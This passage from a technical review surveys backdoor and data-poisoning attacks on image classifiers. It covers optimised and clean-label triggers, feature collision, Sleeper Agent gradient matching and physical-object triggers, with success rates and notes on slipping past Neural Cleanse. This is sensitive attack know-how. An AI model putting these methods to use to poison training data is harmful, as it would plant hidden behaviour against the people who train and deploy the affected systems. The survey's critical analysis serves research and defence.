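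This head start shrinks as the trigger gets fainter. For a trigger of length s, training must change the weights by 5/s if the trigger is arbitrary and by 5/s − 5 if it is optimised. Optimising the trigger therefore reduces the change by 60% at s = 0.6, but by only 10% at s = 0.1, from 50 to 45. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that a very faint trigger depends mostly on the training.

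The larger gradient also changes the margins of images without the trigger, and the clean part of the loss penalises any resulting errors. A network has few ways to avoid these errors when an image has only two pixels. But a photograph has thousands of values, so the network can learn a strong response to a pattern that ordinary images hardly contain.

Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, measured what a perturbation achieves without retraining. They used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and made perturbations for five pairs of a source class and a target class, such as "no entry" and "ahead only". These are the average results when the network had not trained on the perturbation:

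| Largest change per value (of 255) | ASR without retraining |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 28.4% |
| 30 | 74.7% |
| 40 | 90.8% |

After poisoned training, a limit of 10 gave an ASR of 91.6%, slightly more than a limit of 40 gave without it. Retraining therefore cut the limit needed for a similar ASR to about a quarter. Despite the 1.6%, the perturbation itself may have contributed by moving many images closer to the boundary without taking them across.

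*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that a planted trigger usually has a much higher attack success rate than a universal perturbation on a clean model. An attacker who optimises the trigger before planting it gives up some freedom in choosing the pattern so that the model can learn it more easily.

### Pushing a whole class towards the target

Liao and colleagues made their trigger with DeepFool, not the Carlini–Wagner attack. They followed Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' procedure for universal perturbations, but used images from only one source class and aimed each added change at the boundary of a chosen target class. The perturbation does not have to change how the model classifies the images by itself, because later training can make the model assign the perturbed images to the target class.

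When the victim trained a network from scratch, an attacker using separate traffic-sign images and a surrogate model with a different design from the victim's achieved an attack success rate of 90.6% by poisoning 6,000 images, or 2.8% of the training set. Poisoning 10,000 images raised the rate only to 91.6%. An attacker who had the victim's own training images reached 97.6% with 10,000 poisoned copies. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in all three cases.

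The attack also worked when the victim updated an existing network with new data. The attacker put 4 to 10 poisoned images into each batch of 128, and the ASR ranged from 85% to 96%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Access to the existing network's weights helped only a little, since a perturbation from a surrogate was nearly as easy to learn. Further training on clean data gradually removes this kind of backdoor, so the attacker has to maintain it. All these results are for dirty-label poisoning with a limit of 10 steps, and the attacker used the trigger at the same strength in training and at test time.

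In *AdvDoor*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021) named this kind of trigger a targeted universal adversarial perturbation (TUAP). They too built it from perturbations for single images, which DeepFool or another attack can supply, and planted it using false labels. Its ASR was around 98%. Existing detectors caught about 37% of the models poisoned with it, compared with all of those poisoned with an ordinary patch. They caught less than 29% of the poisoned images, compared with more than 80% for the patch.

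This comparison does not separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of shape. Many detectors are designed to find compact, high-contrast objects such as patches, so an arbitrary pattern spread over the whole image might have escaped them as well. The TUAP was also not especially faint. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Gaussian Noise-Based Algorithm for Enhancing Backdoor Attacks*, describe its magnitude as relatively high and its results as unstable across classes. Their version adds a little Gaussian noise at each step, which they say steadies the perturbation's direction. The geometric argument for this is doubtful, because zero-mean noise does not, on average, turn a perturbation towards the boundary.

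### Driving a single neuron

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, borrowed more from Carlini and Wagner. They looked for a faint pattern that strongly activates one neuron connected to the target class, instead of moving images across a boundary. Retraining then teaches the network to associate that activation with the target class.

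They chose the neuron in the penultimate layer, whose outputs the last layer multiplies by weights and adds up to give the logits. The neuron with the largest weight for the target class has the most influence on that logit per unit of activation. Starting from random noise δ₀, they minimised

θ · |A(δ) − 10 · A(δ₀)| + λ · ‖δ‖ₚ,

where A is the neuron's activation and θ and λ are weights. The first term asks for ten times the original activation, and the second penalises the trigger's size under the L2, L0 or L∞ norm.

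The two terms conflict because a stronger activation usually requires a larger pattern. Li and colleagues therefore let the activation term dominate for up to 2,000 steps. They then reduced θ to a value such as 0.001 and shrank the pattern in ever smaller steps to preserve the activation they had gained, stopping when the norm reached a preset threshold.

Li and colleagues applied Carlini and Wagner's tanh function only once, after the search, instead of at every step. Their L0 and L∞ versions follow the original attack more closely, with the same pixel freezing and shrinking threshold. Their method omits the margin loss, κ and the search over the trade-off constant c, so it would be wrong to call these Carlini–Wagner triggers.

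The search feeds the network only the trigger, so Li and colleagues added the trigger to 10,000 test images to check that it still activated the neuron on real inputs. The average activation rose from 0.22 to 0.63 for the L2 trigger, from 0.31 to 0.99 for L0 and from 0.20 to 0.72 for L∞. They measured these activations in the backdoored models, so the increases include any effect of retraining as well as the trigger's own.

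To plant the backdoor, they added the trigger to random training images, changed the labels to the target and retrained an existing ResNet-18 network. Before the attack, its accuracy was 92.48% on CIFAR-10, 73.44% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 95.31% on GTSRB. The table compares their triggers with the Trojaning attack of 2017, which also drives chosen neurons but does not try to keep its trigger faint. The poisoning rate was 5%, and the accuracies suggest that the dataset was CIFAR-10:

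| Trigger | L2 norm | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaning attack | 23.7 | 91.51% | 100% |
| L2 version | 20.0 | 91.02% | 96.44% |
| L0 version | 24.0 | 91.17% | 99.77% |
| L∞ version | 6.1 | 91.18% | 99.50% |

Smaller triggers also worked on the two CIFAR datasets, where the ASR stayed above 90% at every L2 norm tested, from 1 to 10. On GTSRB, it passed 80% only when the norm exceeded 9. The L0 triggers were the easiest to learn, reaching 90% ASR within a few passes through the training data, while the L2 triggers took more than ten. A few strongly changed pixels are evidently easier for a network to learn than a weak pattern across the whole image, but they are also easier for people to see.

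The norms are hard to interpret because their scale is unclear. Several tests used an L∞ norm of 0.1, which presumably refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, since a tenth of a brightness step would be lost when the image was saved. On that scale, 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the common limit of 8. An L2 norm of 10 on the same scale, spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, would average 46 steps per value. That is hard to reconcile with the high similarity scores for these triggers, so the norms may refer to inputs that the program had already rescaled.

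### Scoring visibility with PASS and LPIPS

To show that their triggers were invisible, Li and colleagues used two scores meant to approximate human judgement, rather than relying on norms.

The Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS) first aligns the two images, correcting for differences such as a small shift or a change of viewing angle. It then computes their structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small blocks and averages the results. Identical images score 1. For a block with mean brightness μ in one image and ν in the other, the brightness part is

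(2μν + C) / (μ² + ν² + C),

where C is about 6.5 on the 0–255 scale and prevents division by zero. If every pixel in a block rises from 100 to 110, the block scores 0.995. If every pixel rises from 10 to 20, it scores 0.80. The same ten steps count for much more in a dark area, a distinction that no Lp norm makes.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a network trained to recognise photographs and compares their activations at several layers. It combines the differences using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference.

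| Dataset and score | Trojaning attack | L2 = 10 | L0 = 5 | L∞ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PASS | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, LPIPS | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-100, PASS | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-100, LPIPS | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| GTSRB, PASS | 0.892 | 0.991 | 0.961 | 0.890 |
| GTSRB, LPIPS | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The L2 trigger scored best throughout. The L∞ trigger was less clearly successful, since its PASS on traffic signs was slightly worse than the visible Trojaning trigger's. On the CIFAR images, the L0 trigger is fainter by one of the two scores and the L∞ trigger is fainter by the other.

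These scores come from formulas, and nobody asked people whether they could see the triggers. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) asked people about 20 published attacks, including AdvDoor and both of the patterns that Liao and colleagues tried. From more than 1,500 questionnaire responses, they concluded that most of the attacks made visible changes and that image-quality scores were still a poor substitute for human judgement. They also computed LPIPS for ordinary one-image attacks, getting 0.005 for PGD with a limit of 8 steps and 0.0002 for Carlini–Wagner. Every trigger in the table scores higher than PGD did, most of them several times higher, although the images and possibly the scoring network differ. "Less visible than the Trojaning attack" is therefore a safer description of these triggers than "invisible".

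### Why some of these backdoors escaped Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse searches for a label that an unusually small pattern can produce from images of all the other classes. Li and colleagues ran it on a traffic-sign network with their triggers planted in three ways:

| Backdoor | L2 trigger | L0 trigger | L∞ trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign becomes label 28 | Flags 28 | Flags 0 and 28 | Flags 11 and 28 |
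| Only label 4 becomes label 7 | Flags 0, 1 and 2 | Flags 0 and 1 | Flags 0, 1 and 2 |
| Each of the 43 labels has its own trigger | No flag (index 1.80) | No flag (index 1.22) | No flag (index 1.57) |

Neural Cleanse found the target label whenever the trigger worked on images of every class, however faint the trigger was. It missed label 7 with triggers of the same size when the backdoor applied to only one source class, because such a backdoor did not guarantee that a small pattern could move images of all the other classes to that label. When every label had its own trigger, small patterns could move images to any label, so no label stood out from the median and the anomaly index stayed below 2.

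The trigger therefore escaped detection because of the choice of classes, not because it was faint or optimised. A trigger that Li and colleagues had not optimised, a text hidden in the pixel values, escaped in the same two arrangements. Their claim to evade detection also needs some qualification in the single-pair case, where Neural Cleanse flagged two or three labels. These were the wrong labels, but a defender would still have received a warning. A clean network of the same design might produce similar false alarms, in which case the warning would be little evidence of a backdoor.

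### Keeping the labels correct

All the triggers described so far depend on false labels. Clean-label poisoning uses correct labels, which makes the trigger much harder for the network to learn. An image of a bird labeled "bird" already contains enough information for the network to classify it correctly, so learning the trigger as well does little to reduce the training error.

The slope of the cross-entropy loss shows how large the difference can be. In a two-class network, the slope is 0.993 for a falsely labelled image whose label trails by 5 logits, and 0.007 for a correctly labelled image whose label leads by 5. The correctly labelled image therefore affects the weights about 150 times less. The effects are closer in size at the start of training, before the network has learned either the birds or the trigger. A clean-label trigger has to be easy enough for the network to learn in that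 period.

*Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) optimised a universal trigger pattern to move videos of other classes towards the target class. It also perturbed the poisoned videos so that the network would learn less from their real content. An earlier clean-label method had an attack success rate of only 1.1% on the same kind of video data. However, the optimised trigger was a small coloured patch that was easy to see.

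Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, made a faint version for an attacker who has images of the target class but none of the victim's other training data. For an attack on CIFAR-10, they first trained a surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet, a different collection of photographs with no classes in common, and then trained it briefly on the target class. With this surrogate, they looked for a shared perturbation that minimises

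Σ cross-entropy(x + δ, t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255,

where the sum runs over images x that already belong to the target class t. The perturbation makes birds look even more like birds to the network. Zeng and colleagues describe it as pointing towards the inside of the class, and argue that this direction depends less on where the boundaries with other classes happen to lie. The search is a fixed-budget method like PGD, and uses neither the margin loss nor the tanh substitution.

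They then added the pattern to a few images of the target class and left the labels alone. At test time, they multiplied it by three, which raised the limit to 48/255. Any input could then serve as the source:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Clean accuracy, with and without backdoor | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 95.20%, 95.59% | 97.36% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 | 0.024% | 93.28%, 93.64% | 99.89% |
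| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 64.65%, 64.82% | 85.81% |

The poisoned images are a tiny share of each training set, but Guo and colleagues distinguish this rate from the poisoning rate within one class, which is higher. The 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images are 0.5% of the target class. Tiny-ImageNet has only 500 images per class, so its 50 poisoned images are 10% of the target class, and someone who inspected that class alone would find one quite soon.

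The attack also worked when the surrogate and victim models had different architectures. Across nine surrogate-victim pairs drawn from three architectures on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. With a training limit of only 2/255, the success rate was still about 31%.

Tripling the trigger makes these results harder to compare with others. Zeng and colleagues justify it by arguing that people check test inputs less carefully than training data, which is plausible for a system that answers in real time. But 48 steps is more than the 40 at which the perturbation in the traffic-sign experiments fooled an unpoisoned network nine times in ten. Some of the ASR might therefore come from a weakness that the network would have had without poisoning. Zeng and colleagues list an ASR of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 network, which would rule this out if they measured it with the tripled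 trigger, but they do not say whether they did.

The same uncertainty affects optimised patterns generally. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), targeted PGD often made backdoored models output the backdoor's target label without the original trigger. The success rate alone could not show whether the new perturbations used the backdoor or some unrelated weakness.

Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, kept the limit at 16/255 in both training and testing. They made a TUAP for one source class and one target class on a surrogate, using an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, and used it as the trigger. Simply adding it to 500 target-class images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, gave average ASRs between 82% and 96% on three architectures. On MNIST, where they allowed 64/255, the average was 79%, but some pairs of digits did far worse, such as 3 to 1, which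 worked only 25% of the time. They suspected that those digits were so easy to recognise that the network did not rely on the trigger.

Their remedy was to adjust each poisoned image separately, within the same limit. Training on a set of images moves the weights in a direction given by the gradient of the loss. Lederer and colleagues changed the poisoned images to minimise

1 − cos(g₁, g₂),

where g₁ is the weight gradient from the poisoned images with their correct labels, and g₂ is the gradient that would teach the network to give triggered source images the target label. If the two point the same way, ordinary training on the poisoned images also teaches the backdoor.

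| Victim | Trigger added directly | With aligned gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.43% | 90.65% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 96.30% | 98.51% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 94.11% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, small network | 78.72% | 97.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the optimised trigger evidently accounted for most of the attack's success even without the alignment. The alignment helped more on MNIST, where it fixed many of the failures.

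The CIFAR-10 victim networks scored 82% to 86% on clean images, compared with 95% in the Narcissus experiments, and a better-trained victim might respond differently. Unlike Narcissus, the attack also requires the victim's training set. When the surrogate and victim had different architectures, the ASR was between 77% and 96% for five of the six combinations, but only 32% with a MobileNetV2 surrogate and a ResNet-18 victim. In a small trial on larger images, which used ten ImageNet classes and tested one pair of them, the ASR was 76%.

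Lederer and colleagues also reran Narcissus without strengthening the trigger at test time. With 500 poisoned images, its ASR was 59% on ResNet-18, 78% on VGG11 and 85% on MobileNetV2. Zeng and colleagues had reached 97% on ResNet-18 with 25 poisoned images and the trigger tripled at test time. The training set-ups differed, so the tripling may not explain the whole gap, but the trigger's strength at test time deserves as much attention as the budget for the poisoned images.

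### Optimised and arbitrary triggers of the same size

Several of these papers claim that an optimised trigger works better than an arbitrary one. The comparison is fair only if both triggers are the same size and are tested with the same number of poisoned images and the same training.

Lederer and colleagues come closest to this. They replaced their faint pattern with a patch of 8 × 8 pixels and compared it with an unoptimised coloured patch of the same size. Both attacks used the same surrogate and the same gradient alignment:

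| Victim | Arbitrary patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.42% | 95.92% |
| VGG11 | 25.25% | 97.35% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.00% | 41.68% |

The average gain is 46 points. The smallest gain was on MobileNetV2, where the search for a universal patch had also gone badly. Lederer and colleagues found that larger gains generally went with more successful searches. This fits the linear example, where a trigger that moves the margin less on its own leaves more for training to do. However, a patch is not a faint trigger, and the head start might be smaller under a tight perturbation budget.

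For faint patterns, the best evidence is from Liao and colleagues, who compared their perturbation with a plain grid that brightens one pixel in every block of four. Both had a limit of 10 steps. The table gives the results for the largest number of poisoned images, which was 10,000 for training from scratch and 10 per batch for updates:

| Victim's training and attacker's data | Grid | Optimised perturbation |
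|---|---|---|
| From scratch, separate data | 50.9% | 91.6% |
| From scratch, victim's data | 88.2% | 97.6% |
| Update, separate data | 80.6% | 93.1% |
| Update, victim's data | 87.7% | 91.5% |

The optimised perturbation did better in every comparison and usually reduced clean accuracy less. But the two were equal in size only under L∞. The grid leaves three-quarters of the pixels unchanged, so its L2 norm on a 32 × 32 colour image is about 277 on the 0–255 scale, while a perturbation that used the full limit everywhere would reach 554. Liao and colleagues also found that the grid at 10 steps did about as well as the optimised perturbation at 6. At 6 steps, the optimised perturbation's L2 norm could be as high as 333, so for equal results the grid may have been smaller under L2. Images with the grid were also slightly more similar to the originals on their own similarity measure. Blurring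 hardly affected the grid, but it lowered the ASR of the optimised perturbation by about 35%.

The advantage also depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, both patterns exceeded 98% for the one pair of classes tested. On MNIST, a grid that changed pixels by a single brightness step reached nearly 100% with only ten poisoned images, so the optimised version was not tested.

Optimisation seems to make the greatest difference in clean-label poisoning. Zeng and colleagues compared their trigger, Narcissus, with an existing one called Blend, which mixes a fixed pattern into the image with a limit of 51/255. They planted both in the same number of correctly labelled images, and Blend was the larger trigger in training and at test time. Blend's ASR was 1.4% on CIFAR-10, 1.6% on PubFig and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, while Narcissus reached 97%, nearly 100% and 86%. An arbitrary clean-label trigger could exceed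 90% on CIFAR-10, but only when the attacker poisoned 70% of the target class, and the network's accuracy on that class then fell from 94% to about 85%.

With false labels, a network can learn an extremely faint arbitrary pattern if it trains for long enough. Li and colleagues wrote the word "Apple", repeated 100 times, into the lowest bits of the pixel values. In a 32 × 32 colour image, the 4,000 bits of this text replace the lowest bit of all 3,072 values and the next bit of 928 of them, so no value changes by more than 3 steps. On CIFAR-10, this trigger had a PASS of 0.9997 and an LPIPS of 0.00014, far better than any of their optimised triggers. Its ASR was 96.6% when they poisoned 4% of one source class. Shorter texts, which make fainter patterns, took longer to learn. A text of 600 characters took 11 passes through the data, and one of 200 characters took 300.

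## Small perturbations that hide the poisoning

An attacker who supplies poisoned data has to get the images past inspection but may not need to hide the trigger later. A patch on a road sign, for example, only has to work for a moment. Several attacks therefore limit the distortion of the training images but leave the trigger visible at test time. They also keep the labels correct, so they need a way to make the network learn the trigger from images it could classify without it. Narcissus used a faint pattern that resembled the target class, but an attacker who wants to use a sticker or a pair of sunglasses can't choose the pattern so freely.

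### Making correctly labelled images harder to learn

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first tested how easily false labels reveal an attack. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy CIFAR-10 images and ran it on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned using the BadNets method. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned images, whose labels were plainly wrong.

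Correcting the labels removes this evidence but makes the attack much less effective. Turner and colleagues stamped the same trigger, a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in one corner, only on images that already belonged to the target class. Even with 1,250 stamped images, a quarter of the class, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes, whereas 75 images were enough when the labels were false.

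Their solution was to perturb each image before stamping it, so that a network would find it hard to classify:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label. They solved this with PGD on a separate network that had undergone adversarial training. A correctly labelled bird normally has little effect on the weights. If the perturbation makes its label trail by 5 logits, the image affects them as strongly as a falsely labelled one, although a person still sees a bird. Training then has to find something else in the image that predicts "bird", and the trigger is the easiest thing to learn.

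Turner and colleagues limited each perturbation to an L2 norm of 300 on the 0–255 scale, which averages about 5 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly. All the perturbed images that they inspected still matched their labels. With 75 poisoned images, which is 1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Clean accuracy didn't noticeably change unless they poisoned the whole class, in which case the network stopped recognising that class without the trigger.

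They also checked that the network was relying on the trigger. During training, the loss on the poisoned images was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout.

An image can be hard to classify without being useful for this attack. Turner and colleagues also used a generative network to blend images towards another class, but this worked less well. Adding a lot of random noise was counterproductive. An earlier manuscript, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, offers an explanation. At test time, the trigger has to outweigh the clear features of some other class. Blended or noisy images have only weak features, so the network can fit them with a weak response to the trigger. Adversarially perturbed images contain features of a wrong class, so the network has to respond strongly to the trigger to overcome them.

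The stamped pattern is still in the training data, where someone could notice it. A fainter version, which brightened or darkened each pixel by 16 steps, no longer worked with 75 images but did with 300. The attacker could also train with the faint pattern and use the full-strength one at test time. Whenever the faint pattern had an ASR above 20%, the full-strength one reached nearly 100%.

Random flips and crops, which many training programs apply to images, made a trigger in one corner almost useless. With copies of the pattern in all four corners, the same flips and crops increased the attack success rate. Turner and colleagues suspected that flipping and cropping made the learning task harder, which led the network to depend more on the trigger.

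### Matching the features of a triggered image

Hidden-trigger poisoning removes the pattern from the training images. It relies on the layers before the last one, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer calculates the logits from these features, so two images with the same features get the same label.

Feature collision, a 2018 method by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, uses this to make a network misclassify one particular photograph s. The attacker takes an image x from the target class and minimises

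‖φ(x + δ) − φ(s)‖₂² + β‖δ‖₂²,

where φ gives the features and β weights the distortion. Saha and colleagues adapted the idea to backdoors by pasting a patch on s and replacing the penalty with a limit:

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(s with patch)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Suppose x shows a bird and s shows a dog. The altered photograph still looks like a bird and has the label "bird", but its features are close to those of a dog with a patch. If the victim keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains only the last one, that layer learns to label such features "bird". A dog with the patch then gets the same label at test time, although the training data never contained the patch.

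Feature collision has the same general form as the Carlini–Wagner objective, but Saha and colleagues' version has little in common with it:

| | Carlini–Wagner, L2 version | Feature collision | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity that measures progress | Margin of the target class | Distance to a photograph's features | Distance to a patched photograph's features |
| Point at which it stops mattering | Target leads by κ | Features match exactly | Features match exactly |
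| Control of distortion | L2 penalty | L2 penalty | Hard L∞ limit |
| Constant that sets the balance | c | β | None, only the limit ε |

Replacing the margin with a distance also changes how the penalty behaves. Suppose a network has a single feature that responds to two pixels with gradient (3, 4), and the wanted value is 5 higher than the current one. A perturbation of length s along the gradient gives the feature-collision objective

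(5 − 5s)² + βs²,

which is smallest at s = 25/(25 + β). That is 0.96 for β = 1 and 0.5 for β = 25. The features never quite match, however small β is, because the push towards a match fades as the distance shrinks. In the linear example, the Carlini–Wagner attack reached its goal at a length of 1 for every c above 0.4. With a hard limit of 0.5 on the length, the feature-matching search also stops at 0.5, but the attacker has chosen that figure directly.

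When Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced feature collision in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, one of the supposedly clean-label images, a cat, became unrecognisable because the perturbation had no size limit. They replaced the penalty with an L∞ limit to compare the method fairly with others.

They also tested Saha and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, with 800 poisoned images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. It succeeded in 69% of trials when the attacker had access to the victim's network (a modified AlexNet) and the victim retrained only the last layer. The success rate was 18% against a ResNet-18 victim and below 20% when the attacker and victim used different architectures.

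### Why feature matching fails when training starts from scratch

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) point out in *MetaPoison* that feature collision works only if the attacker knows the network that computes the features and if that network changes little after the poisoning. If the victim trains a network from scratch, it learns different features. The altered bird and the patched dog, which had nearly the same features in the attacker's network, may be far apart in the new one. If they are, training on the altered bird does not affect how the new network classifies patched dogs.

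The measured success rates are close to zero. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, with victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images and a perturbation limit of 8/255, Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded in 2.67% of trials and feature collision in 1.33%. *Sleeper Agent* reports an average attack success rate of 4.09% for Saha and colleagues' attack with 500 poisoned images and a limit of 16/255.

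The label-consistent attack did no better in these two tests, at 1.00% and 3.66%, but for a different reason. It doesn't depend on shared features, and Turner and colleagues had designed it for training from scratch. Both tests applied the L∞ limit to the stamped pattern as well as the perturbation, so the pattern was much fainter than in the original attack. The benchmark also used random flips and crops, which Turner and colleagues had found to defeat a trigger in one corner. The low figures are therefore little guide to how the attack performs with a visible trigger, though they show that it depends on one.

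An attacker who expects training from scratch has to predict how the poisoned images will affect the victim's weights. The problem has two levels:

minimise loss(triggered images, t; θ(δ)), where θ(δ) are the weights after training on the poisoned data.

Solving for the perturbations exactly would mean computing gradients through an entire training run for every change to the images. Huang and colleagues approximate this by looking only two training steps ahead. They average the result over 24 networks at different stages of training, so that the images don't depend on one set of weights.

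MetaPoison uses Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss on logits as its outer loss. It runs PGD with Adam, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels and limiting colour shifts separately, rather than looking for the smallest perturbation. Its aim is also narrower than a backdoor's, since it makes a network mislabel one chosen, unaltered photograph.

### Gradient matching in Sleeper Agent

Gradient matching avoids simulating future training steps. *Sleeper Agent* minimises 1 − cos(g₁, g₂), where g₁ is the weight gradient from the poisoned images and g₂ is the weight gradient that would teach the backdoor. When making the poison, it uses the trigger patch only to calculate g₂, and the poisoned images contain only small perturbations. Lederer and colleagues later used the same formula but put their trigger in the training images.

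The formula compares the directions of g₁ and g₂ and ignores their lengths. If g₂ is (3, 4) and g₁ is (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the formula gives 1. If g₁ is instead (0.3, 0.4), the formula gives 0 because the directions agree, although g₁ is only a tenth as long as g₂. Ten training steps on images with this smaller gradient would move the weights about as far as one step on patched images with false labels.

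A longer g₁ would implant the backdoor faster, so *Sleeper Agent* poisons the images with the largest gradients. These tend to be hard for the network to classify, so choosing them has some of the same effect as the label-consistent attack's use of PGD to make images harder to classify. *Sleeper Agent* also retrains its surrogate on the current poisoned images four times during its 250 optimisation steps.

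On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and a limit of 16/255, each addition made a large difference:

| Version of the attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom right corner | 19.25% |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and selected images | 63.49% |
| Random positions, retraining and selected images | 85.27% |

The victim model was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and its clean accuracy was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% without poisoning. The ASR was 73% on MobileNetV2 and 75% on VGG11. These figures are averages over random pairs of classes, and individual pairs range from near-total success to very little.

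Both the number of images and the size of the perturbations matter. With a limit of 16/255, the ASR was 25% for 50 images, 50% for 100 and 72% for 250. With 500 images, it depended on the limit as follows:

| Largest change per value (of 255) | ASR |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37.32% |
| 10 | 55.75% |
| 12 | 63.31% |
| 14 | 78.03% |
| 16 | 85.27% |

At 8/255, the common limit for adversarial examples, the attack loses more than half of its success.

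In these tests, the attacker used the victim's architecture but not its weights. Poisoned images made on a single ResNet-18 had an attack success rate of 29% on MobileNetV2 and 32% on VGG11. Images made on a mixture of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34 surrogates did better, reaching 70% on ResNet-18 and 46% on VGG11, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has good reason to train several surrogates.

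On ImageNet, the ASR was 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. The attacker poisoned 0.05% of the training images, which is about 640 images, or roughly half of a single class. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, more than on CIFAR-10. Without surrogate retraining, the ASR on ResNet-18 was 22%.

*Sleeper Agent* can also poison images from any class, since a gradient can point in the right direction whatever the label. This is harder, with an attack success rate of 42% for 500 images and 67% for 1,500, but it would avoid concentrating the altered images in one class.

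### Physical objects as triggers

A digital patch has the same pixels every time, but a real object's appearance changes with distance, angle and lighting. Dao, Doan and Wong extended gradient matching to such objects in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (AAAI 2026). They photographed volunteers wearing accessories, and cats with objects such as a tennis ball or a phone. The attacker uses these photographs to calculate g₂ and hides the resulting perturbations in correctly labelled images of the target class.

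The victim fine-tunes a network that has already learned from a large dataset, which is an easier setting for the attacker than training from scratch. The attacker knows its architecture. In the main test, the attacker poisoned 26 to 30 images, a tenth of the target class, with a limit of 16/255. These are the ASRs when the victim updated the whole network:

| Trigger | Object photographs with false labels | Label-consistent attack | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
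|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.5% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | 100.0% | 1.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | 73.0% | 0.9% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| Phone | 56.4% | 0.0% | 61.5% | 32.2% |

Dao and colleagues conclude that their attacks can beat poisoning with false labels. For the tennis ball, the lead is smaller than the variation over three trials, so it is safer to say that the attacks work about as well. Even that is surprising, because their training images have correct labels and contain no trigger. The label-consistent attack had to use a digital picture of each object, which probably explains why it failed on real objects.

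The feature-matching version matches the average features of the poisoned images to those of the triggered images. Saha and colleagues' attack, which had an ASR of about 1% or less in a separate comparison, instead pairs each poisoned image with one triggered image. The feature-matching version works much better on faces than on animals, presumably because sunglasses always sit in the same place and cover much of what identifies a person.

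The gradient-matching version borrows more from Carlini and Wagner than the earlier hidden-trigger attacks do. To calculate g₂, it can replace cross-entropy with

max( Z(x)ₛ − Z(x)ₜ , −κ ),

where s is the source class and t is the target. This is the Carlini–Wagner loss with the source's logit in place of the highest other logit. Triggered images on which the target already leads by κ no longer affect g₂. Dao and colleagues found that this loss worked better and suggested that it helps to include the source's logit. That can't be the whole reason, since cross-entropy depends on the same logit through softmax.

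They also offer an alternative to the hard limit, which tends to leave visible grain on faces. It is a penalty

max( |δ| − ε , 0 )

on each value, together with a term that smooths differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty has the same form as the one in Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack. However, Carlini and Wagner keep lowering their threshold τ until the attack fails, whereas ε stays fixed here. The method has no tanh substitution or search over c either, so it is still a fixed-budget attack, with a limit that it enforces less strictly.

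With both changes and a different way of sampling the surrogate's weights, gradient matching had an ASR of 74% for the tennis ball and 66% for the phone, compared with 63% and 51% for *Sleeper Agent*. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because its soft penalty allows some values to exceed 16 steps, while *Sleeper Agent* kept every value within that limit.

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, tested a similar penalty by itself. For one pair of faces with ε = 8/255, the ASR rose from 52% under the hard limit to 98% under the penalty. The image-quality scores imply that the typical change fell from about 8 steps per value to 3.6. The hard limit had evidently pushed almost every value to the maximum, including many where the change helped the attack little. One pair is weak evidence, but the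 gains in faintness and ASR are both large.

In the same experiments, a version of MetaPoison adapted to physical triggers had an attack success rate of zero for nine of ten pairs of classes, so success with a single photograph doesn't easily carry over to a backdoor.

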